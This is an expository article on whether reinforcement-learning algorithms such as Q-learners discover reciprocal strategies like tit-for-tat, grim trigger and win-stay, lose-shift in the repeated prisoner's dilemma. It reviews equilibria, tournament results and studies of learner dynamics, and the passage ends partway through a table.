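# Whether learning algorithms discover reciprocal cooperation in repeated games

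## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and what it means to discover reciprocity

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. In any one round, each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Biologists, economists and computer scientists use the game to study reciprocity, which means making one's own cooperation depend on whether the other player cooperated. The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

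People worked out tit-for-tat by thinking about the game. A learning algorithm whose only feedback is its own payoff may or may not discover it, or any other form of reciprocity, depending on the kind of learner. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that two learners that each adjust their strategy to raise their own payoff usually end up defecting. If both also account for how the other learns, they reach tit-for-tat. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) proved that another type of learner can settle on steady cooperation, though by a different rule from tit-for-tat. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that pricing algorithms in a simulated market kept prices high by punishing price cuts,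 without communicating.

### The game and its equilibria

The usual payoffs are these, with Player 1's payoff first in each pair.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are T = 5 for defecting on a cooperator, R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for cooperating with a defector. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. It is therefore the better move in a single round whatever the other player does, but two players who both reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. Taking turns exploiting each other would earn each player an average of 2.5 per round, which is still less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

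Repetition changes the calculation because the other player can respond. Suppose Player 2 uses grim trigger, which cooperates until anyone defects and then defects forever. The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player puts on next round's payoff relative to this round's. It can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round. Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). Defecting brings 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which sums to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting when δ is one half or more. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14.

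Reciprocity can sustain cooperation only if the game is open-ended. If both players know which round is the last, neither can punish anything done in it, so both defect. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. When the end is fixed and known, the only equilibrium is therefore defection in every round (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986, *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*). An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player could earn more by switching alone.

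A repeated game with an open-ended future has a great many equilibria. The folk theorem says that if the players are patient enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs is the outcome of some equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the other can hold them to. In the game above, that lowest payoff is 1, the payoff from mutual defection. Mutual cooperation therefore qualifies, as does an unequal arrangement in which Player 1 defects in three rounds out of every five while Player 2 always cooperates. The average payoffs are then 4.2 for Player 1 and 1.2 for Player 2, who accepts this because the alternative is an average of 1. Permanent defection by both players is also an equilibrium, however patient they are.

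The first difficulty for a learner is that, besides finding a good strategy, it has to end up at one of many equilibria, some of them bad. Bertrand and colleagues likewise point out that, for their own algorithms, we learn little from a proof that a learner reaches an equilibrium unless we also know which one.

### Five simple strategies

Much of the research is limited to memory-one strategies, which depend only on what both players did in the last round. The last round has four possible outcomes, so an opening move and four further moves, one for each outcome, describe such a strategy completely. In the table, C means cooperate and D means defect.

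| Strategy | First move | After both cooperated | After I cooperated, other defected | After I defected, other cooperated | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |

Grim trigger requires a memory of only one round. It defects if either player defected in the previous round, so after any defection it defects in every later round. Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats a move that earned 5 or 3 and changes one that earned 1 or 0. In other words, it cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise.

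Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift all start by cooperating, and two players using the same one of these strategies keep cooperating until one of them defects, perhaps by accident. Two tit-for-tat players then take turns defecting, each in reply to the other's last defection, and average 2.5 per round. Two grim-trigger players defect forever and get 1 per round. Two win-stay, lose-shift players both defect for one round, see that their moves matched, and return to cooperating.

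### How tit-for-tat became famous

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and ran them against one another in a round robin. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament, which had 14 entries. It also won the second, which had 63, even though the entrants knew about its earlier success. Axelrod concluded that tit-for-tat won because it is never the first to defect, retaliates at once, forgives at once, does not try to outdo its partner, and is easy to understand.

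Later work suggests that victory depended more on the other entries than it had seemed. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran code for the 63 entries running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the replays. Another 31% went to an entry by Otto Borufsen that plays much like tit-for-tat but has extra routines for escaping runs of alternating or mutual defection. Cooperation was common, at an average rate of 75%, partly because many entrants had designed their programs to cooperate with tit-for-tat.

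Knight and colleagues then added 209 strategies from a modern software library. In the combined field of 272, Borufsen's program was the best of the original entries, in 16th place. Strategies produced by automated training, mostly with evolutionary methods, took eleven of the first thirteen places, partly by exploiting weak opponents. When the researchers instead kept the original 63 and flipped one move in a hundred at random, tit-for-tat lost its lead there as well. Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, similarly concluded from Axelrod's first tournament that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the measure of success and the payoffs chosen. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, had already simulated evolving populations of players in which win-stay, lose-shift emerged as a rival to tit-for-tat.

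Tit-for-tat is a poor yardstick for learning algorithms if it is the only one, because a learner that doesn't find it might have found a strategy that scores higher against the partners it met. Axelrod's contest ranked programs that people had already written, so a strategy's success there is no evidence that a learner starting from nothing would find it.

### Two ways of learning from payoffs

Q-learning is a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. A Q-learner that remembers the last round distinguishes four situations and has two moves in each, so its whole knowledge of the game is eight numbers. It usually takes the move with the higher estimate. With a small probability ε, the exploration rate, it makes a random move instead, so that it keeps gathering evidence about moves it currently rates as worse. After each round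 it revises one of the eight numbers:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + δ × max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

Here, s is the situation the learner was in, a is the move it made, r is the payoff it received, and s′ is the situation it is in now. max Q(s′, ·) is the higher of the learner's two estimates for s′. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

Suppose α = 0.1, δ = 0.9, and both players cooperated last round. The learner now defects, which it currently values at 22, while its partner cooperates again. It receives 5 and moves to the situation "I defected, the other cooperated", where the higher of its two estimates is 14. The bracket comes to 5 + 0.9 × 14 − 22 = −4.4, so the new estimate is 22 − 0.44 = 21.56. The estimated value of defecting fell even though it earned the highest payoff in the game, because it led to a situation with low estimates. If the partner did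 not retaliate against defections, the higher estimate in that situation might be 30, and the same payoff of 5 would have raised the value to 23. In this way, the learner can pick up on a partner's retaliation from payoffs alone.

Policy-gradient learning adjusts the strategy directly. The learner has parameters that set its probability of cooperating in each situation. It estimates how a slight change in each parameter would affect its expected total payoff, then moves all of them a small step in the direction that raises the total. For example, if cooperating more often after mutual cooperation would raise the total, that probability goes up. Foerster and colleagues call a learner that does only this a naive learner, since at each step it treats the other player's strategy as fixed. It is also an independent learner, meaning that it maximises its own reward and treats the other player as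 part of its environment.

Q-learning's estimates are proven to converge to the true values if the environment follows fixed rules and the learner keeps trying every move in every situation. A partner who is also learning breaks the first condition, because the value of a move depends on the partner's strategy, which keeps changing.

Early experience also pushes both learners towards defection. Before either has learned anything, both may play more or less at random, and the best reply to a player who flips a coin is to defect, which earns 3 a round on average, while cooperating earns 1.5. Bertrand and colleagues point out that if their Q-learners chose every move by a coin flip, the only strategy consistent with the resulting estimates would be to always defect. A learner can benefit from reciprocity only once its partner's behaviour has begun to depend on its own.

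### What "without being told" requires

For a learner to discover reciprocity without being told, its reward must be only its own payoff, because a bonus for the other player's welfare would change the game. If each learner's reward were the sum of both payoffs, cooperating with a cooperator would bring 6 and defecting 5, while cooperating with a defector would bring 5 and defecting 2. Cooperation would be the better move in both cases, so a learner could learn to cooperate without taking its partner's moves into account.

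Following a scripted rule does not count as discovery, for the same reason. Foerster and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Lerer and Peysakhovich, that trains one fully cooperative policy and one defecting policy, then builds a tit-for-tat player by switching between them. This player reciprocates, and the method carries over to games far more complicated than the prisoner's dilemma, but the designers supplied the switching rule. Telling a language model to "cooperate as long as your partner does" would likewise give it the strategy.

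Even under these conditions a designer can supply part of the solution, and the experiments differ in how much:

- **What the learner remembers.** A learner with no memory of past rounds cannot retaliate at all. One that remembers a single round has only 16 fixed rules to choose among (two moves in each of four situations), and tit-for-tat is one of them. With two rounds of memory the number rises to 65,536.
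- **Its starting values.** The cooperative result of Bertrand and colleagues depends on initial estimates that are optimistic, that is, higher than the true values of the moves. Those estimates lead the learner away from permanent defection.
- **Its partners.** A learner might train against a copy of itself, against another learner, or against a fixed strategy. If the partner is a tit-for-tat program, the reciprocity is already present in the surroundings, and the learner needs only to find that cooperating with it pays.
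- **Its learning rule.** The rule that reached tit-for-tat in the work of Foerster and colleagues contains an extra term for the effect of one player's strategy on the other's next learning step. The term never mentions cooperation, yet it builds in the fact that the partner responds.
- **Its training text.** A language model has almost certainly read about the prisoner's dilemma, Axelrod and tit-for-tat before it plays its first round.

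These all affect how much of the result we can attribute to learning, though none of them amounts to telling the learner what to do. A result that disappears when the starting values or the partners change is weaker evidence of discovery than one that persists.

### Three tests

Even a high rate of cooperation leaves open what the players have learned. Three tests help to tell the possibilities apart.

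1. **Do the players cooperate?** The share of cooperative moves answers this, or the average payoff, which should be near 3.
2. **Does each player's cooperation depend on the other's behaviour?** For a memory-one learner one can read the answer off its four moves. For anything more complicated, the experimenter can force one player to defect and watch the other. In the pricing simulations of Calvano and colleagues, a phase of punishment follows, and then a gradual return to cooperation.
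3. **Would deviating lose money?** Here one holds a player's strategy fixed and works out whether its partner could earn more by doing something else. If so, the cooperation lasts only as long as the partner fails to notice.

Applied to pairs of identical players from the table of strategies, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the tests give the following.

| Both players use | Do they cooperate? | Is cooperation conditional? | Does deviating lose money? |
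|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Yes | No | Never |
| Always defect | No | No | Always |
| Tit-for-tat | Yes | Yes | If δ is above 2/3 |
| Grim trigger | Yes | Yes | If δ is above 1/2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Yes | Yes | Never |

The last row may be surprising, because win-stay, lose-shift does punish defection, but only for one round. A player who defects on it gains 2 in that round (5 instead of 3), loses 2 in the next (1 instead of 3), and then returns to mutual cooperation. Anyone who discounts the future at all therefore gains by defecting. Bertrand and colleagues give the general condition for stable cooperation, which is that δ must exceed (T − R)/(R − P). This threshold is exactly 1 for these payoffs, but raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4 lowers it to one third. The same learned rule can therefore sustain cooperation in one experiment and be open to exploitation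 in another, so the payoffs have to be checked each time.

Tit-for-tat also has a weakness, which is that a player can do better by not carrying out the punishment. Against another tit-for-tat player, retaliating after a single defection sets off the alternation that averages 2.5 a round, while letting the defection pass would restore 3. A patient player would rather forgive, so a learner that follows its own payoffs has reason to drift away from tit-for-tat even when its partner is playing it.

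## Q-learners that remember the last round

A Q-learner with one round of memory can represent tit-for-tat. It does so when its eight estimates are higher for cooperation in the two situations where the other player has just cooperated, and higher for defection in the two where the other player has just defected. The learner will reach such estimates only if those moves earn the most against its partner. The easiest partner to analyse is a program that plays tit-for-tat and never learns.

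### One learner against a tit-for-tat player

The program copies the learner's last move, so with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the learner has three plans worth considering. Cooperating in every round is worth 3/(1 − δ) and defecting forever is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), both the same as against grim trigger. Alternating between defecting and cooperating brings 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 5/(1 − δ²).

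Because 1 − δ² equals (1 − δ)(1 + δ), cooperating is worth at least as much as alternating when 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, that is, when δ is at least 2/3. Cooperating beats defecting forever at any δ above 1/2, so the comparison with alternating determines whether cooperating is the best reply. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, solved the same problem for general payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to defect always if δ is below 1/4, to alternate if δ is between 1/4 and 2/3, and to cooperate in every situation if δ is above 2/3.

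At δ = 0.9, the true values of the learner's moves are these.

| Last round | Partner's next move | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | C | 30 | 29.3 |
| Learner cooperated, partner defected | C | 30 | 29.3 |
| Learner defected, partner cooperated | D | 27 | 25.3 |
| Both defected | D | 27 | 25.3 |

Cooperating scores higher in all four situations, even when the partner has just defected on the learner, because forgiving a tit-for-tat player yields more points than retaliating. The learner therefore learns to always cooperate, so only the partner reciprocates. Against a permanent defector, the same strategy would score 0 in every round until the learner revised its estimates.

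The table also shows why tit-for-tat is not a best reply to itself. The program's next move depends only on the learner's last move, so "both cooperated" and "learner cooperated, partner defected" are the same problem for the learner, with the same pair of values. The learner should make the same move in both, but tit-for-tat cooperates after the first and defects after the second. Usui and Ueda found a single exception. When T + S = R + P and δ = (T − R)/(R − S), cooperating and defecting are worth the same in every situation, so any strategy is a best reply. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 do not satisfy the first equation.

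Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained a variety of Q-learners against tit-for-tat and against one another. The learners differed in how many past rounds they saw, how long they explored, and whether they stored their estimates in a lookup table or a recurrent neural network, which can in principle retain information from any number of rounds back. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat but had difficulty against another learner. Sandholm and Crites attributed this difficulty to the partner's changing behaviour and to its lack of a built-in policy for encouraging cooperation, which tit-for-tat has. The learners that did best saw more past rounds, used lookup tables and explored for longer.

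The success against tit-for-tat is evidence that a Q-learner can detect retaliation and adapt to it. Learning to retaliate is harder, because the learner has to find it worthwhile to punish a partner whose own behaviour is still changing.

### Which strategies two learners can settle on

Suppose two Q-learners take turns learning a best reply while the other's strategy stays fixed. Player 2 starts with tit-for-tat, and δ = 0.9. Player 1 learns to cooperate in every situation. Player 2 then learns to defect, which earns 5 a round against a player who always cooperates. Player 1 then learns to defect as well, since defecting against a defector earns 1 a round and cooperating earns 0. After that, neither player has any reason to change again.

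Usui and Ueda analysed learning in this turn-taking form. They checked all 16 memory-one strategies for symmetric fixed points, meaning strategies that are best replies to themselves in all four situations, including those the players never reach. They found three: always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift.

Usui and Ueda solved the equations case by case, but a shorter argument leads to the same three strategies. A memory-one partner's next move depends only on this round's moves, so the learner's best move depends only on what its partner is about to do this round. Suppose both players use the same strategy and one of them has just defected alone. If the strategy now gives the two players different moves, as tit-for-tat does, it can be a best reply to itself only if it is best to defect on a partner who is about to cooperate and to cooperate with one who is about to defect.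 But after mutual cooperation both players make the same move, so matching the partner's move would also have to be best, which is a contradiction. This eliminates eight of the 16 strategies.

If two players use the same one of the other eight strategies, they always make the same move as each other. Always defect survives, because cooperating with a permanent defector lowers a player's payoff by 1 and doesn't change the defector's later moves. Each of the other seven cooperates in some situation, where a player could defect and collect T instead of R. Defecting there is unprofitable only if it leads to lower later payoffs than cooperating does. The strategy must therefore cooperate after mutual cooperation and defect after a one-sided defection. Only grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift do both, and they differ only after mutual defection.

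The worse future deters defection only if δ is large enough. Against grim trigger, defecting brings T once and P forever after, so cooperating is better if δ > (T − R)/(T − P). Win-stay, lose-shift punishes for only one round, so cooperating against it is better if R + δR > T + δP, which gives the condition stated earlier, δ > (T − R)/(R − P).

| Both players use | Fixed point if δ exceeds | With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | With payoffs 5, 4, 1, 0 |
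|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | No minimum | Always | Always |
| Grim trigger | (T − R)/(T − P) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | (T − R)/(R − P) | 1, so never | 1/3 |

With the usual payoffs, then, grim trigger is the only cooperative strategy on which two such learners could settle.

Two learners might also settle on different strategies. Meylahn and Janssen (2021) allowed for this in *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games* by building a graph that links strategies to their best replies and searching it for pairs that are best replies to each other. The prisoner's dilemma has only three such pairs, in which both players use always defect, grim trigger, or win-stay, lose-shift. Longer memories allow more pairs, and Ueda, in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*,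 gave three examples of strategies with two rounds of memory that are best replies to themselves.

Learning could stop at a fixed point, but a learner may never reach it or may stop somewhere else. Usui and Ueda ran simulations with payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0, in which a Q-learner that explored in 1% of its moves played a partner with a fixed strategy. When the partner played win-stay, lose-shift, the Q-learner learned the same strategy at δ = 0.9 and always defect at δ = 0.2, as the theory predicts for values above and below the threshold of 2/3.

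Against grim trigger at δ = 0.2, the best reply is to always defect, but the learner adopted grim trigger. A grim-trigger player never cooperates again after a defection, so the learner could defect against a cooperating opponent only once. It therefore updated its estimate of that defection's value only once, and the estimate stayed far too low. When Usui and Ueda made the grim-trigger player err in one move out of a hundred, that player sometimes went back to cooperating. The learner could then try the defection repeatedly, and it learned to always defect.

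### From permanent defection to win-stay, lose-shift

Always defect is a fixed point at every discount factor, and early random play pushes learners towards it. Bertrand and colleagues' theorem describes how learners can leave it. The theorem applies to a Q-learner that remembers one round and plays against a copy of itself, when the payoffs and discount factor make win-stay, lose-shift a fixed point.

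The simplest version has no exploration, so both players always make the move they rate higher. Take payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0 with δ = 0.5. Permanent mutual defection is then worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and permanent mutual cooperation is worth 8. Alternating between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, starting with defection, is worth (1 + 0.5 × 4)/(1 − 0.25) = 4. The theorem covers learners that start out rating defection higher in every situation, provided that

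- the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection lies between 2 and 4,
- the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation lies between 4 and 8, and
- the estimate for defecting after mutual defection is lower than the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation.

These starting values meet the conditions.

| Last round | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
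| Both defected | 3 | 4 |
| Both cooperated | 5 | 6 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, and with mutual defection as the opening situation, learning goes through three phases.

1. **Always defect.** Both players defect and earn 1 a round. The only estimate they revise is the one for defecting after mutual defection, which falls from 4 towards its true value of 2. After 14 rounds it drops below 3, the untouched estimate for cooperating, and both players switch to cooperating after mutual defection.
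2. **Lose-shift.** The players now cooperate after mutual defection and defect in every other situation, a rule that Bertrand and colleagues call lose-shift. They alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 6 towards 4, because each such defection earns only 1. After eight more rounds it drops below 5, the estimate for cooperating.
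3. **Win-stay, lose-shift.** Both players now cooperate after mutual cooperation as well as after mutual defection. Their estimate for continued cooperation rises from 5 towards 8, so they have no reason to switch again.

Each condition on the starting values prevents the learners from getting stuck. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection started at 1.5, the estimate for defecting would never fall to that level, and the players would defect forever. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation started at 3, the players would keep playing lose-shift and cooperate only every other round. If it started above 8, it would fall as they cooperated, possibly below the estimate for defecting. Bertrand and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the learners fail to learn win-stay, lose-shift when a condition isn't met.

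The players abandon defection because it earns less than their optimistic starting estimate for cooperation, which they have not tried. Bertrand and colleagues suggest producing such optimistic values through a period of random play, so a designer need not choose them. In the example, a learner whose partner flips coins comes to value defecting at 6 and cooperating at 5 in every situation, far above the 2 that permanent defection is worth. Those values fall slightly outside the theorem's ranges, but in this example they also lead to win-stay, lose-shift.

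The final strategy retaliates because the learners start out defecting in every situation. Without exploration, the two copies always make the same move, so neither ever defects alone, and their initial response to a one-sided defection remains unchanged. Although they learn when to cooperate, they never test whether punishment increases their payoffs.

Bertrand and colleagues extended the theorem to learners that explore. If the learning rate α and the exploration rate are small enough, the learners reach either lose-shift or win-stay, lose-shift with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. The time this takes grows in proportion to 1/α. The proof bounds how many exploratory moves the players are likely to make and how far those moves can shift the estimates, so the learners still keep their initial habit of defecting after one-sided defections. In simulations with 100 runs of 2,000 rounds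 for each setting, cooperation was most likely when both rates were low and never emerged when the players made their lower-rated move 20% of the time.

The most restrictive assumption is self-play, which Bertrand and colleagues call the major limitation of their analysis. Both players choose their moves from one shared table of estimates, so they change strategy in the same round. Two learners with separate tables could change at different times. If only one of them switched to cooperating after mutual defection, it would earn 0 and lower its estimate for cooperating, while its partner would earn 5 and raise its estimate for defecting. The shared table removes this coordination problem, which causes much of the difficulty independent learners have in cooperating.

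They also ran deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. A designer can't set a network's starting estimates directly, so the network first trained for 500 rounds against a random player and learned to defect in every situation. It then played against itself, starting with random moves and gradually reducing exploration to 1% of moves. The network again reached win-stay, lose-shift, but by a different path. It began to cooperate after one-sided defections, then after mutual defection, and then after mutual cooperation. It returned to defecting after one-sided defections only around the 6,000th training step. These runs are better evidence of learned reciprocity than the theorem is, because the network gave up retaliation and then acquired it again during training, although they still pair a learner with a copy of itself.

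### Learners that never stop exploring

Theoretical results of this kind concern the strategies that learners eventually settle on. But a learner that keeps exploring and revising its estimates at constant rates never settles permanently, because chance runs of exploratory moves eventually overturn any strategy it holds.

In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) studied a close relative of Q-learning with constant exploration and found that random fluctuations in learning can promote cooperation. Their two players had separate Q-tables. According to Bertrand and colleagues, the players moved among several strategies but spent most of the time in win-stay, lose-shift. Cooperation can therefore occur without self-play, although the proof requires it.

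Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used simulations to map which payoffs and discount factors lead Q-learners with one-round memory to cooperate. The learners explored at constant rates between 1% and 10%. Schaefer counted a pair of strategies as cooperative if it restored cooperation after mutual defection and did not let one player repeatedly exploit the other. The boundary between cooperation and defection was about the same for optimistic and pessimistic starting values. The learners' cooperation rates correlated above 0.8 with those of people who had played the game in laboratory experiments under similar conditions, so similar payoffs and discount factors favour cooperation in both groups, though people may arrive at it by a quite different process.

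*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) derived a boundary from theory. Its two learners have separate tables, one round of memory, and constant learning and exploration rates. Each learner has 16 possible strategies, so there are 256 possible pairs. Meylahn and Schäfer proved that, if the learning rate is low enough, the learners keep returning to every pair in which each strategy is a best reply to at least one strategy. They therefore measured cooperation by the share of time the learners spend in cooperative pairs.

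Their boundary compares how hard it is to dislodge learners from win-stay, lose-shift and from always defect. A learner changes strategy when the order of its two estimates flips in some situation, and a flip is most likely where the estimates are closest. Without exploration, the gaps are easy to work out. If both players always defect, defecting beats cooperating by P − S in every situation. If both play win-stay, lose-shift, the estimates are closest when both are about to cooperate, and the gap there is R − T + δ(R − P). Win-stay, lose-shift has the larger gap if

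δ > (T + P − R − S)/(R − P).

This is stricter than the condition for win-stay, lose-shift to be a fixed point, because the numerator contains an extra P − S. With exploration at rate ε, the boundary becomes

δᶜ = 2(T + P − R − S) / ( (1 − ε) × [ 2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T) ] ).

With T = 1, S = 0, P = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and R = 0.8, the numerator is 0.6 and the denominator is 0.9 × (1.4 − 0.17) = 1.107, so δᶜ is about 0.54. Win-stay, lose-shift is a fixed point for discount factors from about 0.35. Between 0.35 and 0.54, the learners could settle on it, but the formula predicts that defection will dominate. If R = 0.6, δᶜ rises to about 1.31. No discount factor is that high, so cooperation should never dominate.

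In the self-play theorem's worked example, with payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.5, a learner with a shared table moves from permanent defection to win-stay, lose-shift in 22 rounds and stays there. For the same payoffs, the formula gives a boundary of 2/3 without exploration and about 0.85 at ε = 0.1. Two separate learners that never stop exploring should therefore spend more of their time defecting at δ = 0.5.

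Meylahn and Schäfer describe the boundary as heuristic because it ignores differences in how strongly the estimates fluctuate under each strategy. They tested it in 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates. They ran each combination ten times for 200 million rounds, with starting values that included very optimistic, very pessimistic and random ones, as well as the exact values for each of the three fixed points.

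Starting values had little effect when the learning and exploration rates were high enough: the share of time spent in each strategy was nearly the same across the ten runs. At lower rates, the learners changed strategy so seldom that 200 million rounds were too few to erase the effect of where they started. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore kept both rates at 0.1 or above in the main test. Optimistic starting values, which the self-play theorem requires, thus matter less for learners that explore a lot and play for a very long time.

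They scored the boundary's predictions with a version of the F1 measure in which perfect classification scores 1 and a rule that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5. Most scores were between 0.85 and 0.95. Predictions of whether cooperative strategies took up most of the time scored around 0.91 or 0.92, and predictions of whether the players spent most rounds in mutual defection scored about 0.95. Predictions of whether the players spent at least half of all rounds in mutual cooperation scored only 0.6 to 0.7. Near the boundary and beyond it, one player often cooperated while the other defected, and the two played each role about equally often. The formula therefore predicts well when learners escape mutual defection, but is much less accurate about whether they then cooperate most of the time.

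Meylahn and Schäfer tracked five strategies, measuring how much of the time both players used the same one. They chose the three fixed points, plus always cooperate and lose-shift, which had been common in preliminary runs. On average, these five accounted for 77% to 90% of the time, depending on the learning and exploration rates. Tit-for-tat was not common enough to be included. Other learning rules can reach it, such as the one Foerster and colleagues designed to account for the partner's learning, but it is not a fixed point for Q-learners.

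Grim trigger was almost absent, although it is a fixed point over a wider range of discount factors than win-stay, lose-shift. When learners explore, one random defection is enough to end cooperation between two grim-trigger players, and only a chance round in which both cooperate can restart it. The players therefore spend most of their time in mutual defection and gain little from the strategy. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this removes the only cooperative fixed point. The boundary for those payoffs is 1.5 even without exploration, so Q-learners that remember one round and never stop exploring should mostly defect, however heavily they weigh the future.

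## Cooperation among learners that remember nothing

In simulations, two Q-learners that remember no past rounds often cooperate most of the time, although they ought to end up defecting. Each learner has only two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting, so it can't reciprocate, and defecting gives it a higher payoff whatever its partner does.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, traced this to how the learners form their estimates. In their version of the game, each of two players has two dollars and decides whether to put the money into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. A player cooperates by investing the money and defects by keeping it.

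| Payoff | Formula | With g = 1.2 | With g = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (defecting on a cooperator) | 2 + g | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| R (mutual cooperation) | 2g | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| P (mutual defection) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| S (cooperating with a defector) | g | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Defecting earns 2 − g more than cooperating, whichever move the partner makes. A higher g reduces this advantage and makes mutual cooperation more valuable.

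Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two learners with separate estimates, a learning rate of 0.05, a discount factor of 0.9 and an exploration rate of 0.1. Both learners started with estimates above the value of permanent mutual cooperation (36 when g = 1.8). They settled into mutual defection at low values of g. At higher values they mostly cooperated, with irregular spells of defection.

### How the estimates become linked

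After each round, a learner revises only its estimate for the move it made. That estimate moves a twentieth of the way towards a target, which is the payoff plus 0.9 times the learner's higher estimate. If g = 1.8 and the higher estimate is 35, the targets are as follows.

| What happened | Payoff | Estimate that changes | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3.6 | Cooperating | 35.1 |
| Only the learner defected | 3.8 | Defecting | 35.3 |
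| Only the learner cooperated | 1.8 | Cooperating | 33.3 |
| Both defected | 2 | Defecting | 33.5 |

While both players cooperate, each occasionally defects at random and earns slightly more, so its estimate for defecting creeps upwards. Eventually one player, say Player 1, estimates that defecting earns more than cooperating and starts to defect. Player 2 is still cooperating and now earns only 1.8 a round, so its estimate for cooperating soon drops below its estimate for defecting, and it defects too. Once both defect, their estimates for defecting fall quickly. Their estimates for cooperating still reflect the earlier rounds of mutual cooperation and hardly change, because neither player is cooperating. Soon the estimates for defecting fall below those for cooperating, and both players return to cooperating.

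The spells of defection can be very short. When the estimate for defecting starts at 35, one random defection against a cooperator raises it by 0.015, while one round of mutual defection lowers it by 0.075. The learners defect at random in about 5% of rounds, so one round of mutual defection cancels the gains from five random defections, or roughly 100 rounds of experimenting.

The learners explore independently, but each one's payoff depends on both moves, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link spontaneous coupling. Each learner overrates cooperation because its evidence about cooperating comes mostly from rounds in which its partner also cooperated, and it rarely cooperates for long with a defector.

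One player's defection leads to the other's, but only by changing the other's estimates. From the outside, this cycle can look like retaliation, and Banchio and Mantegazza describe the outcome as indistinguishable from a market in which firms punish one another but observe each other imperfectly. If Player 2 stopped learning while it preferred to cooperate, Player 1 could defect in every round and collect 3.8 almost every time. An experimenter who tests for reciprocity by forcing a defection should therefore switch off learning first. Another useful test is to pair the learner with a partner that always cooperates, since tit-for-tat keeps cooperating with such a partner, whereas a memoryless Q-learner learns to defect.

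### How much temptation cooperation can survive

Random moves make the cycle hard to analyse directly, so Banchio and Mantegazza used what they call a fluid approximation. If rounds came a thousand times as often and each update were a thousand times smaller, chance events would average out and the estimates would follow a smooth path. At each point, the path follows the direction of the average update the learners would make there.

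This direction changes abruptly where a learner's two estimates are equal, because its preferred move switches. If both learners start with the same estimates, the path is always in one of two regions, one where both prefer cooperating and one where both prefer defecting. Along part of the boundary between them, the path in each region heads towards the other. Estimates that reach this part of the boundary stay on it and slide along it until they come to rest. The resting point is the smooth counterpart of the cycle. There, each learner rates the two moves equally and divides its time between them.

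Such a point exists if

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

With an exploration rate of 0.1, g must therefore exceed about 1.1. A second formula gives the share of time that the learners prefer cooperating at the resting point.

| g | Gain from defecting | Exploration rate must be below | Time preferring cooperation at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.095 | No such point |
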